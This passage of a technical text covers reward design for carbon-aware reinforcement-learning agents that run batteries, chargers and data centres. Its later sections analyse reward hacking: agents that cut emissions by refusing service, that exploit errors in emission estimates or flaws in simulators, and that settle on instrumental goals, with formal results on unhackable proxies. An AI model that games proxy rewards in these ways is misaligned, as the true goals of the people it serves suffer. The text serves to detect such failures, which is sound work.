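3. Measure the policy's average emissions, E.
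4. Replace λ with λ + α(E − d), or with zero if the result is negative, and return to step 2.

The step size α controls how quickly λ changes. The multiplier λ rises when the agent emits more than the cap allows, which increases the penalty on emissions, and falls when the agent emits less.

The five-price battery from the previous section, which adds 3,000 tonnes of CO2 a year without a penalty, shows the process. Suppose the cap is 1,800 tonnes and α is 0.005. If the agent finds the best policy in every round, training goes as follows:

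| Round | λ (€ per tonne) | Emissions (tonnes per year) | Excess over the cap | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3,000 | 1,200 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 2,400 | 600 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 2,400 | 600 | 12 |
| 4 | 12 | 1,800 | 0 | 12 |

In each round, the agent's reward is a weighted sum with an emissions weight of λ. The multiplier λ is therefore a carbon price set through training rather than by the designer. It works much like the price in a permit market, which rises until companies want no more permits than the government has issued.

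The multiplier λ doesn't always converge. At a cap of 1,500 tonnes, the agent emits 1,800 tonnes when λ is below about €15.93 and 1,200 when it is above, so λ swings between €15 and €16.50. At €15.93, the agent gets the same reward whether or not it trades on days when gas costs €54, and making half of those trades would meet the cap exactly. The owner would earn the same €15.93 from each additional tonne the cap allowed.

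The same thing happens with policies A, B and C under a cap of 50 tonnes. The agent chooses A when λ is below €1 and C when it is above, and it never chooses B. Averaged over many rounds, the results match those of the coin toss. But a designer who saves only the last policy may end up with A, which emits twice the cap. To get B, the designer has to compare deterministic policies directly, because adjusting a multiplier can only produce policies that a weight could also produce.

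With a cap, the designer sets a quantity of emissions instead of a price. This suits an owner with a fixed emissions budget, whether from a company target or a regulator. A cap and a fixed weight also have different effects when the market changes. If all five gas prices rose by €10, an agent with a fixed weight of €12 would go back to making every trade and emit 3,000 tonnes. To keep emissions to a cap of 1,800 tonnes, the multiplier λ would have to rise to between €26 and €33. This adjustment works only if training continues, because a frozen policy no longer responds to λ.

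An emissions cap has two drawbacks. An agent below its cap has no reason to avoid emitting another tonne, even if avoiding it would cost almost nothing. A strict cap can also impose a very high price per tonne that nobody chose. The final value of λ shows this price, so the designer should report it alongside profit and emissions.

### Strict priority

Under strict priority, the second objective matters only when two policies tie on the first. Mathematicians call this lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. The owner of the battery above would choose A if profit came first, but C if emissions came first, because no amount of profit could then justify one more kilogram of CO2.

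To give emissions strict priority, a designer finds the lowest emissions that any policy can achieve, then solves an ordinary cap problem to find the most profitable policy at that level. Exact ties are rare among trained policies, so the designer needs to allow a tolerance. With profit first and a 5% tolerance, for example, the designer minimises emissions among all policies that earn at least 95% of the maximum profit. For the five-price battery, that tolerance is enough to drop the trades with the narrowest margin and avoid 600 tonnes of emissions a year. Owners often find it easier to choose a tolerance than to put a value on a tonne of emissions.

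A very large weight can imitate strict priority when there are a finite number of policies to compare. If their profits differ by at most €100,000 and their emissions by at least 0.1 tonnes, any weight above €1 million a tonne will give the policy with lower emissions the higher score. But weights that large can make training unstable. If emissions can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, there may be no finite weight large enough. Vamplew and colleagues use strict priority, or lexicographic order, as their example of a preference that a single number can't represent.

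Strict priority suits safety better than it suits CO2. In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani (2026) trained an agent to drive a simulated 44-tonne electric truck on a motorway. Before each decision, a filter blocked lane changes when the gaps to other vehicles were too small, regardless of what the agent might have gained. Without the filter, training produced fewer collision-free policies on the Pareto front. A similar filter could block individual battery trades that are forecast to raise emissions, which is close to the limit on each trade that Dupont and colleagues prefer.

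### Choosing the weight after training

A designer can also avoid choosing a weight before training by including the weight in the agent's state, alongside the hour and the price, and training the agent on many weights. After training, a person enters a weight, and the same neural network behaves accordingly.

Hayes and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the objectives separate in this way. First, people change their minds, and an agent that already has a policy for the new preference can stay in service instead of being retrained. Second, separate scores make decisions easier to explain. If a household robot breaks a vase, a person learns little from being told that swerving would have reduced a combined score by 3.451. Being told that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the dog by 0.5% is more useful, because they can then dispute either the estimate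 or the priority.

The truck agent has three objectives, safety, driver time and electricity, all measured in euros. The truck earns €4.41 for reaching the end of a 3 km stretch and loses €1,000 in a collision. The driver costs €50 an hour, and electricity costs €0.50 per kilowatt-hour. Because the units match, equal weights give the net amount of money, and other weights show how far a user's priorities depart from it. After a million training steps, Pathare and colleagues tested 500 combinations of weights on five trips each.

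On an empty road, the resulting policies traded time against electricity much as expected:

| Policy | Average speed | Electricity | Driver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest that arrived | 69 km/h | €1.63 | €2.20 | €3.83 |
| Cheapest that arrived | 74 km/h | €1.72 | €2.02 | €3.74 |
| Fastest | 83 km/h | €2.35 | €1.80 | €4.15 |

The cheapest policy cost within 2% of the calculated optimum of €3.68. The fastest policy was less efficient. Driving steadily at 83 km/h would cost less than €3.70 by the study's cost formula.

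Two other policies on the front averaged less than 7 km/h and never arrived. They used almost no electricity, and the simulation ended the trip before the driver's cost exceeded about €2.80. Their total cost was just under €3, less than that of any truck that finished. They are on the front because it compares only driver time and electricity, while the payment for arriving belongs to the safety objective. In medium traffic, 11 of the 22 policies on the front failed to arrive on at least some trips. A Pareto front that leaves out an objective can therefore include policies that are cheap but useless. With only five trips for each of 500 settings, some policies may also be on the front by luck.

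The network didn't always produce the best policy for the weight it was given. Pathare and colleagues tested the agent on 50 weights after half a million steps in medium traffic. The average score was 0.34 with the best policy they had found for each weight and −0.30 with the policy the network produced when given that weight, though the second figure varied a lot between runs. An operator would do better to choose from a table of tested results than to rely on the weight alone.

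### When one objective is harder to learn

A single network may also learn one objective much better than another. *BoreaRL* (Dsouza, Ofosu and colleagues, 2025) simulates a northern forest in which an agent tries to store carbon in trees and soil while keeping the permafrost below frozen. Each year for 50 years, the agent can plant or thin trees and change the share of conifers. The carbon reward depends mainly on how much carbon the forest gains that year. The thaw reward depends on the heat flowing into and out of the deep soil, with warming counting 2.5 times as much as cooling.

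The objectives conflict in complicated ways. Dense conifers take up a lot of carbon and, by keeping snow off the ground, let the winter cold reach the soil, but their dark needles absorb more heat in summer.

Agents trained only on carbon improved quickly, but those trained only on thaw barely improved, even on a single site with fixed weather. Dsouza and colleagues explain that planting trees soon affects the carbon reward, whereas its effect on the permafrost is delayed and noisy. The weight can't be the cause of the poor learning on thaw, because these agents had all their weight on it. Some of the home-battery agents in the previous section, which did worse with more weight on carbon, may have had a similar problem.

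Dsouza and colleagues then trained three agents that received the weight as an input, with sites and weather that varied between runs. They compared the agents by hypervolume, which measures how much of the range of possible results a set of policies dominates, so higher is better.

| Method | Hypervolume |
|---|---|
| Agent that skips some training sites | 84.3 |
| Standard policy-gradient agent | 23.6 |
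| Agent trained on a random weight in each run | 14.2 |
| Fixed rule: all conifers | 21.4 |
| Fixed rule: 1,000 trees per hectare | 20.6 |

Two of the three agents did only slightly better than a fixed rule, or did worse than it. The third succeeded by skipping sites where learning was going badly. The network that ranked the sites was random and untrained, so the gain came from consistently avoiding some sites rather than from any knowledge of forestry.

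In the weaker agents, raising an objective's weight more often failed to improve that objective. An optimal policy can't behave like this. Suppose the best policy at weight w₁ earns profit P₁ with emissions E₁, and the best policy at a higher weight w₂ earns P₂ with emissions E₂. Since each is the best at its own weight,

P₁ − w₁E₁ ≥ P₂ − w₁E₂

P₂ − w₂E₂ ≥ P₁ − w₂E₁

Adding the two lines and cancelling the profits leaves (w₂ − w₁)(E₁ − E₂) ≥ 0, so E₂ can't be larger than E₁. If a battery's emissions clearly rise as the weight on emissions rises, the agent hasn't learned the best policies, and the designer can detect this without knowing those policies.

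### Many policies from one starting point

Another way to offer a choice is to train a separate policy for each weight, but this is slow if each one starts from scratch. In *MIRACL*, Rachman, Tingey and colleagues (2026) reduced the training needed for simulated supply chains with three objectives: profit, greenhouse gas emissions and equal service to different retailers. They first trained one general policy on many randomly varied supply chains. The method kept shifting the weights away from results it had already found, to explore more trade-offs. For a new supply chain, they made 21 copies of the general policy, gave each its own weights and trained it briefly. They repeated this with ten random starting points, for a total of 210 runs.

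| Network | Sites | Brief training | Training from scratch | Hypervolume compared with existing methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 7 | 14 minutes | 84 minutes | about 10% higher |
| Moderate | 13 | 47 minutes | 95 minutes | about 6% higher |
| Complex | 24 | 77 minutes | 111 minutes | about 20% lower |

The general policy took another 8 to 14 minutes to train, but it only had to be trained once. The shortfall on the complex network was measured against the method that trains from scratch, and it wasn't statistically significant with ten runs of each. Brief training therefore looks worthwhile for small networks, but its benefit for large ones is uncertain. Rachman and colleagues found a strong trade-off between profit and emissions, while unequal service was only weakly related to either. They rescaled every objective to run from 0 to 1 before applying the weights, so the weights don't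 correspond to a price per tonne.

Because MIRACL normally uses weighted sums, it can miss policies that lie in a dent in the trade-off curve. Rachman and colleagues tested an alternative, the Tchebycheff method, which scores a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal result. For the battery with policies A, B and C, the ideal is a profit of €100 with no emissions. If a tonne counts as much as a euro, the largest shortfall is 100 for A and C and 55 for B. The Tchebycheff method therefore selects B, which no weighted sum can select.

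On the simple network, the Tchebycheff method and weighted sums achieved similar hypervolumes, 0.463 and 0.460. Weighted sums had a higher average utility, 0.744 against 0.715, but that measure favours them because it is an average of weighted sums. The similar hypervolumes suggest that the simple network's Pareto front had few significant dents, the regions that weighted sums cannot reach. Rachman and colleagues did not report this comparison for the larger networks.

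### Methods that need a running total

A Tchebycheff score depends on the day's total profit and total emissions, so the best action in the evening can depend on what happened in the morning. The same is true of a daily cap. Suppose a battery may add at most 5 tonnes of emissions a day and each coal trade adds 3. Even at the same hour, price and charge level, a coal trade would break the cap only if the battery had already made one that day. The usual solution is to add the running totals to the agent's state.

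An agent that is meant to earn a steady income also needs to remember what it has received. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the penalty for variable results is large enough, the agent's best choice is the opposite of what it just received, so it has to remember the first number.

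Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent with running totals in its state needs the reward, or an estimate of it, for as long as it operates, whereas an ordinary agent needs it only during training. Earlier research had overlooked this.

In their example, utility is the lower of two objectives' totals. The first step gives 4 points to one objective, chosen at random, and the agent then decides which objective receives another 4. An agent that sees the first reward gives the second to the other objective and always scores 4. An agent that can't see it has to guess, and scores 0 half the time, so it averages 2.

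Replacing the missing reward with an estimate doesn't solve the problem by itself. The average first reward is 2 points for each objective, so the agent can't tell from the estimate which objective is behind. In a second version of the example, the agent can also choose a safe route that always gives 3 points on each objective. An agent trained with visible rewards ignores this route because it expects to score 4, and then averages 2 when it can no longer see the rewards. An agent trained on the estimates from the start takes the safe route and scores 3. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend that designers build a model of the reward and train the agent on the model's estimates if they know the reward will be unavailable once the agent is in use.

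For a battery, revenue is easy to track, but the most accurate emissions rates may not be available until after the trading day. An agent with a daily cap has to calculate its running total of emissions from forecasts, so it should also train on forecasts rather than the revised rates. An agent with a fixed weight still needs a forecast of the current emissions rate, but it doesn't need a running total. Neither does an agent whose multiplier λ came from a cap on average emissions, once λ is fixed.

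### Whether one number is enough

A broader dispute is whether a single reward can express everything people might want from an agent. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from maximising a reward. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would have to learn to recognise utensils, handle them and perhaps persuade children to make less mess. Silver and colleagues treat the reward as a scalar, or single number, and say it can represent weighted combinations of objectives.

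Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums are too limited, because they miss policies in concave regions of the Pareto front and can't express strict priority. They add that an agent given separate rewards can prepare for preferences it doesn't yet have, whereas an agent that has seen only the total can't easily work out what to do when the weights change. Silver and colleagues regard methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases of the general single-reward problem. Vamplew and colleagues argue that the single-reward problem is the special case, because a single reward is a list of rewards with one entry.

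The two papers partly answer different questions. Silver and colleagues mainly ask which abilities an agent will develop, and they explicitly separate this from the claim that a reward can represent every goal. Limits on what a weighted sum can express don't show that an agent with a single reward would fail to become intelligent, but they matter much more to someone designing a reward for a battery.

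Bowling and colleagues prove that a reward for each step can represent a person's preferences if and only if those preferences meet five conditions. One condition, independence, says that if someone prefers one option to another, adding the same chance of a third option to both doesn't reverse the preference. A cap on expected emissions can break this condition. With a cap of 50 tonnes, the battery's owner prefers B to A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether C replaces whichever policy the owner picks. A then averages €50 and 50 tonnes, which meets the cap, and B averages €22.50 and 25 tonnes, so the owner now prefers A.

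Strict priority also violates continuity, which requires that for any three options, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. When emissions come first, C is the best policy, B is in the middle and A is the worst. An even gamble between C and A emits as much as B on average but earns more, so it is better than B. With any lower chance of A, the gamble emits less than B and is still better. With any higher chance, it emits more and is worse. No gamble between C and A is therefore exactly as good as B.

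An owner who values each tonne at a fixed price meets all these conditions for profit and emissions, so one number is enough. An owner with a cap or a strict priority may not. A single reward could still produce policy B, for instance by giving the agent a point each time it does what B would do. Silver and colleagues note that a designer can in principle induce any behaviour with a reward chosen for that purpose, but here the designer would already have to know what B does.

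Vamplew and colleagues also argue that relying on a single reward makes unsafe or unethical behaviour more likely in very capable systems. Separate rewards make conflicts between objectives easier to see, but they don't ensure that anyone checks all of the rewards. The truck agent had separate rewards for safety, time and electricity, and the policies that scored best on two of them never reached their destination.

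## Testing a combined reward and finding its failures

A combined agent's total reward can rise while its emissions get worse. Suppose the emissions weight is €50 a tonne. Early in training, the agent earns €60,000 a year and adds 600 tonnes, for a total of €30,000. Later it earns €85,000 and adds 900 tonnes, for a total of €40,000. The total has risen by a third, and emissions have risen by half. A designer can catch problems like this with four tests, in this order:

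1. Train one agent on profit alone and another on emissions alone, and compare both with an idle battery.
2. Train the combined agent from several random starting points, called seeds, and report profit and emissions separately.
3. Run the trained policies on a later year.
4. Reverse the link between price and emissions in the simulator, and see whether the benefit survives.

The order of the tests matters because a failure in an early test makes the later results hard to interpret. If an agent never learned to cut emissions in the market where it was trained, its failure in another market cannot be attributed to the change of market.

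### Profit alone and emissions alone

The profit-only agent shows what would happen without a carbon term, and the emissions-only agent shows how far the battery could cut emissions. A well-trained combined agent should fall between them on both profit and emissions.

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Both agents cut emissions by about the same amount | Profit and emissions coincide in this market, so the carbon term will matter only if the market changes |
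| The emissions-only agent emits less and earns less | The objectives conflict, and the weight decides between them |
| The emissions-only agent emits more than the profit-only agent | Training has failed, or the reward contains a mistake |
| The emissions-only agent emits more than an idle battery | Training has failed or the reward contains a mistake, because doing nothing would have scored higher |

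One possible mistake is a wrong sign. SustainGym's data-centre environment has an example, at least on paper. Each hour, the agent sets the share of the centre's capacity that is open to jobs, so that flexible work can wait for cleaner electricity. Yeh and colleagues print the reward as

r = d·m + max(0, 0.97w − CΣa)

Here d is the computing load and m is the marginal emissions rate, so the first term is emissions. The second term, applied once a day, measures any shortfall between the capacity the agent opened, CΣa, and 97% of the day's queued work, w. Both terms are penalties, but both have a plus sign, so an agent that maximised this formula would be rewarded for computing in high-emissions hours and leaving jobs undone.

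The printed formula adds its two terms and can never be negative, yet the published chart shows returns below zero, so the code behind the chart probably subtracts both terms. The online documentation, *DatacenterEnv*, also shows plus signs, so a designer has to check the code. A quick test is to run the same load in a low-emissions hour and a high-emissions hour and confirm that the high-emissions hour scores lower. The formula also adds emissions to job-hours without a conversion factor, so it is unclear how many job-hours a tonne of emissions counts for.

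Hewlett Packard's *Custom Reward Functions*, the documentation for another data-centre simulator, explains in a comment that the reward has a minus sign because training maximises the reward, while the designer wants the measured quantity to be small. That quantity is based on the centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use, a ratio that should be close to 1. This measure is risky even with the right sign, because useless computing can improve it. A centre that uses 150 units of energy, 100 of them for computing, has a ratio of 1.5. If it runs another 100 units of useless computing, with 20 units of extra cooling, the ratio falls to 1.35 while energy use rises by 80%.

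### Cutting emissions by refusing service

An agent can also cut emissions by doing less work. A battery agent can stop trading, which adds no emissions but gives up the emissions it could cut on windy nights. A charging agent can leave cars half charged when drivers depart. The designer therefore needs a third score for the service, such as the MWh a battery sells or the charge in departing cars.

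*Emission-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Sustainable Electric Vehicle Charging and Carbon Dioxide Reduction* simulates one day at a workplace car park with 25 charging points, using Irish emission rates from 2023. One controller, an optimiser that could charge cars but not discharge them, emitted only 0.72 kg of CO2 that day without renewable power. At 0.2 kg per kWh, roughly the average for the study's learned agent, those emissions correspond to less than 4 kWh of charging for the whole car park.

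The learned agent can also draw power back out of the cars. Its reward has three penalties:

- 50 points for each kWh it discharges from the cars, which the study also describes as a penalty on wasted renewable energy
- 5 points for each kilogram of CO2
- 50 points multiplied by the shortfall whenever average satisfaction is below 80%

Satisfaction is a car's charge at departure as a share of its target charge. When the researchers removed the penalty on low satisfaction in a scenario with 50% solar power, satisfaction fell from 54% to 29%. But even with the penalty, it averaged only 49% to 56% across the five main scenarios.

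The penalty may be too small. At 50% satisfaction, the shortfall of 0.3 subtracts 15 points from the reward in a time step, while charging 10 kWh at 0.5 kg of emissions per kWh subtracts 25. Because the penalty depends on average satisfaction, it can't exceed 40 points a step, however many cars leave empty.

A simple rule, which charges each car as late as its departure time allows, did better on both emissions and satisfaction in every scenario:

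| Renewable supply | Agent: CO2 | Agent: satisfaction | Late charging: CO2 | Late charging: satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6 kg | 56% | 65.0 kg | 84% |
| 25% wind and solar | 25.5 kg | 53% | 18.3 kg | 85% |
| 50% wind and solar | 10.0 kg | 49% | 0.2 kg | 85% |
| 50% solar | 48.4 kg | 51% | 30.5 kg | 89% |
| 50% wind | 8.5 kg | 52% | 0.0 kg | 89% |

The agent's main advantage was that it rarely overloaded the car park's transformer. In the scenario without renewables, the agent exceeded the limit by 0.5 kWh, compared with 126 kWh for late charging. But in three of the other four scenarios, late charging overloaded the transformer less than the agent did.

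The study also reports the agent's emissions per kWh charged, which were as low as 24 grams. This measure is misleading because the agent also takes energy back out of the cars. Without renewables, it charged 341 kWh and discharged 330, so the cars kept about 10 kWh. In the other four scenarios, it took more energy out of the cars than it put in. Satisfaction stayed near 50% because the charge that cars arrived with also counts toward it.

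The printed formula deducts about 16,500 points for discharging 330 kWh, while an agent that left every charger off would lose at most 40 points in each of the day's 96 steps, or 3,840 in total. Either the code differs from the formula, or training didn't find a policy as good as doing nothing. The study's discharge figures are also inconsistent. With 50% wind and solar, the agent discharged 332 kWh in the main results but only 93 kWh in a later experiment with the same weights.

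That later experiment does support including a carbon term. With 25% wind and solar, removing the CO2 penalty raised emissions from 25 to 49 kg. Doubling the penalty to 10 points sometimes reduced emissions further, but usually with lower satisfaction or more erratic overloads.

### Several seeds

Training starts from random settings, so two runs with the same reward can produce different policies. *Cost-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking and Projection for Battery Energy Storage* (Chen, Kuo and Ou, 2026) trained an agent with five random seeds to run a simulated 10 MWh battery on New York prices. In one test period, the agent earned an average of $18.04 per two weeks, with a standard deviation of $10.33 between seeds. The 95% range for the average is very roughly $5 to $31. A conventional optimiser earned $22.94, which falls within that range, so five runs are too few to tell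 which method is better.

Reporting only the best run hides how much results vary between runs. For their vehicle-charging and power-plant environments, Yeh and colleagues trained three seeds per setting and kept the one that did best in training. This is a sensible way to choose a policy for use, but it gives little information about how the next training run will turn out.

The spread across runs matters as much for emissions as for profit. An average cut of 100 tonnes could come from four runs that each cut 200 tonnes and one that adds 300. A designer who plans to retrain the agent every year would want to know about the fifth run, because a retrained agent could also raise emissions.

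### A later year

Test days picked at random from the training year will have much the same fuel prices and power plants as the training days. A later year is a harder test because the Dutch market changed enough between 2019 and 2022 to reverse the effect of some kinds of storage.

A poor result in a later year may mean that the agent's policy is out of date or that the year is harder for any agent. To find out which, the designer should train a second agent on data from the new conditions and test both on the same unseen days. If only the older agent does badly, its policy is out of date.

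Yeh and colleagues made this comparison in four of SustainGym's five environments. The table compares agents trained before each change with agents trained after it, both running under the new conditions.

| Environment | What changed | Agents trained before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle charging | Drivers' habits and emission rates, from summer 2019 to summer 2021 | Generally slightly worse |
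| Data centre | Emission rates, from May 2019 to May 2021 | About the same |
| Gas plant supplying power and steam | 300 MW of wind power joined the grid | Better |
| Building | The season, from summer to winter | Much worse |

The small loss in vehicle charging isn't very reassuring, because most of the agents did no better than random charging, so they had little skill to lose. The data-centre result could mean that the policies were robust or that they had made little use of emission rates. A designer could find out by feeding the agents scrambled emission rates. If their performance didn't change, they weren't using the rates.

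In the gas-plant tests, agents trained without wind power did better in the windy setting than agents trained in it. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the windy setting varied more and was harder to learn from. When an agent performs poorly after conditions change, retraining it on the newest data alone isn't always the right fix.

All four results are total returns, so they can't show whether an agent lost money, emitted more or failed at its main task. Yeh and colleagues did not run this experiment for the battery. The battery environment can change the season, but it can't represent the closure of old power plants, which could matter more for emissions.

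Chen and colleagues studied a case closer to the battery's. They trained an agent on prices from 2018 and 2019, then ran it in two periods of 2020, before and during New York's pandemic lockdown. During the lockdown, the average daily gap between high and low prices was only 27.8% of its level in the training data. The table shows profit per two weeks, after subtracting $10 in battery wear for each MWh charged or discharged.

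| Controller | February to March | April to June | Energy moved per two weeks, April to June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle battery | $0 | $0 | 0 MWh |
| Rule based on recent prices | −$245 | −$259 | 33.5 MWh |
| Optimiser that ignores wear | −$400 | −$686 | 77.1 MWh |
| Optimiser that counts wear | $37 | $23 | 2.7 MWh |
| Learned agent | $31 | $18 | 2.2 MWh |

The agent stayed profitable mostly by waiting. In two weeks it moved less than a quarter of the battery's capacity. This was a reasonable response to such small price gaps, but a designer who saw only the profit could mistake it for successful trading. A separate program also helped by discouraging trades with thin forecast margins. Without that program, the agent earned $16.45.

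Forecast quality mattered more. In a separate test on one-week periods, the agent earned about $18 with forecasts based on the previous day or week, but only $8.91 with a forecast that assumed prices would stay the same. A designer can run the same test with emissions forecasts of different quality.

The study doesn't evaluate carbon emissions, although its reward includes a credit for selling when the grid is dirtier than the electricity stored in the battery. The credit never becomes a penalty. If the formula measures emissions in kilograms per MWh, selling 1 MWh earns $15 when the grid is 200 kg per MWh dirtier than the stored electricity, and loses nothing when it is 200 kg per MWh cleaner. An agent that makes both trades therefore earns $15 without reducing net emissions.

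### Reversing price and emissions

A later year may not contain the change that matters most, so the designer should also create it in a simulator by keeping every price the same and swapping the emission rates of the coal and gas plants. A profit-only agent that can't see emission rates will trade exactly as before.

The table shows the change in emissions per MWh sold for the earlier trade, in which a battery with 90% efficiency charges at €40 and sells at €60. The change is zero if the agent stops trading. Gas is the cheaper plant in the original market, and coal is cheaper in the reversed one. The combined agents put a weight of €50 a tonne on emissions.

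| Agent | Original market | Reversed market |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | −0.46 t | +0.60 t |
| Combined, unchanged policy that responds to emission rates | −0.46 t | 0 t |
| Combined, unchanged policy that responds only to prices | −0.46 t | +0.60 t |
| Combined, retrained in the reversed market | −0.46 t | 0 t |

If low prices always meant low emissions during training, a combined agent can learn to respond only to prices, because it could earn the full reward without using the emission rates in its state.

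Retraining shows whether the problem is in the reward or in the training data. If the original policy keeps making the coal trade but the retrained one stops, the reward is sound, and the designer should train on both kinds of market. If the retrained agent also keeps trading, the weight is below the break-even of about €26 a tonne, training failed, or the reward contains a mistake.

Even the successful agents only avoid adding emissions in the reversed market. To cut emissions, they would have to buy gas power at €60 and sell it at €40 to displace coal. That would lose €26.67 per MWh sold and earn a carbon credit of only about €23.

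### Exploiting errors in the emissions estimate

An agent can also learn to exploit errors in the emission rates. Suppose the true marginal rate is always 0.5 tonnes per MWh, but the estimates vary randomly between 0.4 and 0.6. An agent with a large emissions weight will buy when the estimate is 0.4 and sell when it is 0.6. If it buys 10 MWh and sells 9, estimated emissions fall by 1.4 tonnes, but actual emissions rise by 0.5 tonnes because the battery loses 1 MWh.

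Errors in the emission rates average out over the day but not over the hours the agent chooses, so rates that are accurate on average can still mislead it. To detect this, the designer can recalculate the emissions with rates from a source not used in training. If the agent is exploiting errors, much of the apparent cut in emissions will disappear, and the gap between the two figures will probably grow as the weight on emissions rises.

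A simulator can also be wrong about the market, for example about which plant responds when the battery charges. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when an agent can choose from a large set of policies, such as every small variation on a given policy. The exceptions are models that rank all policies in their true order and cases in which every policy scores the same.

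The theorem doesn't establish how large the reversals are or whether training will lead to them. The paper also derives a planning horizon short enough to rule out a relaxed version of the problem. But a short horizon may not suit a battery, which has to charge many hours before it sells.

### Harms that the reward leaves out

The tests so far check profit, CO2 and service. SustainGym leaves out water use and other pollutants from energy production, as Yeh and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the rewards described above leave them out too, and a carbon penalty can make an omitted harm worse.

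Suppose a gas engine without exhaust cleaning is marginal when the battery charges, and a coal plant with good filters is marginal when it sells. The figures are invented:

| Plant | Cost (€ per MWh) | CO2 (tonnes per MWh) | Nitrogen oxides (kg per MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas engine | 45 | 0.45 | 2.0 |
| Coal plant | 48 | 0.90 | 0.5 |

With 90% efficiency, each MWh sold loses €2, cuts CO2 by 0.4 tonnes and adds 1.72 kg of nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs. A profit-only agent declines this trade, but an agent with a weight of €30 a tonne accepts it because the €12 carbon credit exceeds the loss, so the carbon penalty causes the extra air pollution. If a kilogram of nitrogen oxides does more than about €5.80 of damage, the trade is harmful overall, even counting the CO2 savings.

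Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study when leaving things out of a reward must eventually do harm. Their model makes these assumptions:

- People value several attributes of the world, and more of each is always better.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum level.
- The agent's reward rises with some of the attributes and leaves out at least one.
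- The agent keeps optimising until its reward reaches the highest possible level, or grows without limit.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the reward ends up at its minimum. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could raise its reward by reducing that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase one that the reward includes. The agent would therefore not have finished optimising.

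Their example is a website that values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Each has a score of at least zero, and the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. Total value is the sum of the scores. Suppose the site starts with scores of 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the agent's reward counts only the first two. As the agent shifts resources towards those two, the total rises to 20, when all four scores are 5, and then falls to 14.1, when the first two reach 7.07 and the others reach zero.

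The second theorem gives conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. The main condition is that the feasible states above any given level of total value are bounded, so an extreme amount of one attribute can't make up for the loss of another. An omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough.

These assumptions only partly fit a battery. Pollutants don't necessarily compete for a shared resource, since one plant often emits several. In the Midwestern study by Li and colleagues, the windier region had smaller increases in all four pollutants. A battery's size also limits the damage it can do. The theorem is therefore a good reason to measure other pollutants, but it doesn't show that they will rise.

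Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better if they update the reward as the world changes. For the battery, this would mean measuring nitrogen oxides during the tests and adding a penalty if they rise. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several that discuss another approach, limiting how hard the agent optimises. In the website example, stopping at a total of 20 would have been best, but someone would have had to measure all four attributes to know when to stop.

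### When a proxy reward is safe

Any reward a designer can write down is a proxy for what people want. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if a policy change that raises the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that this is almost impossible when the agent can choose any stochastic policy (one that may pick its actions at random). Unless one of the two rewards is constant, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does.

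If an agent's emissions weight is €30 a tonne when the true damage is €50, a policy change that earns €40 more and emits one more tonne raises the agent's reward by €10 but lowers the true reward by €10. With so many possible policies, some such change will usually be available. By this definition, almost any error in the emissions weight makes the reward hackable, even if the resulting harm is tiny.

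The result is less strict for a finite list of policies, where Skalse and colleagues prove that some imperfect but unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects a detail of this proof's claim, which fails if the policies lie on a single line when plotted by how often they take each action in each situation. This is because any two rewards that aren't constant must then rank the policies in either the same order or the opposite order.

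That a safe proxy exists doesn't mean the designer has chosen it. Take the four battery policies from the first section, with true damage of €50 a tonne:

| Policy | Profit (€ per year) | Profit minus damage (€ per year) |
|---|---|---|
| A: every profitable trade | 100,000 | 70,000 |
| B: skips low-margin coal trades | 85,000 | 77,500 |
| C: fixed daily timetable | 70,000 | 57,500 |
| D: charges only on wind | 45,000 | 60,000 |

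Profit alone is enough to choose between B and D, because B is better on both measures. It fails when A is also an option, because A earns the most but B is better once the damage is counted.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition for proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if its best policy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. Suppose the battery now runs on timetable C and profit meets the correlation condition. Switching to A raises the true reward from €57,500 to €70,000, so profit is not hackable in this sense. If the battery already runs on B, switching to A lowers the true reward, so profit is hackable. An owner often wants to know whether the new agent will do more harm than the current system, and this definition is closer to that question.

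*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a proxy reward. It proves that, under its assumptions, the best policy for the corrected reward is at least as good as the reference policy. For a battery, however, the feedback would have to include the harms that the original reward left out.

A small error in a reward can have large effects. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses rewards that give some credit for an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards something else. In its main example, even a small credit for the intermediate step makes the best policy stay there and never reach the real goal.

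A full battery is such a step. Suppose a designer pays the agent a bonus of €3 an hour for each MWh in storage, to encourage it to charge before the evening. If the agent sells the contents of a full 10 MWh battery at 6 p.m. and recharges at 2 a.m., the battery is empty for eight hours and the agent loses €240 in bonuses. The coal trade from the first section earns €220, so the agent would earn more by keeping the battery full and never selling.

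## Pricing carbon in the market instead of in the reward

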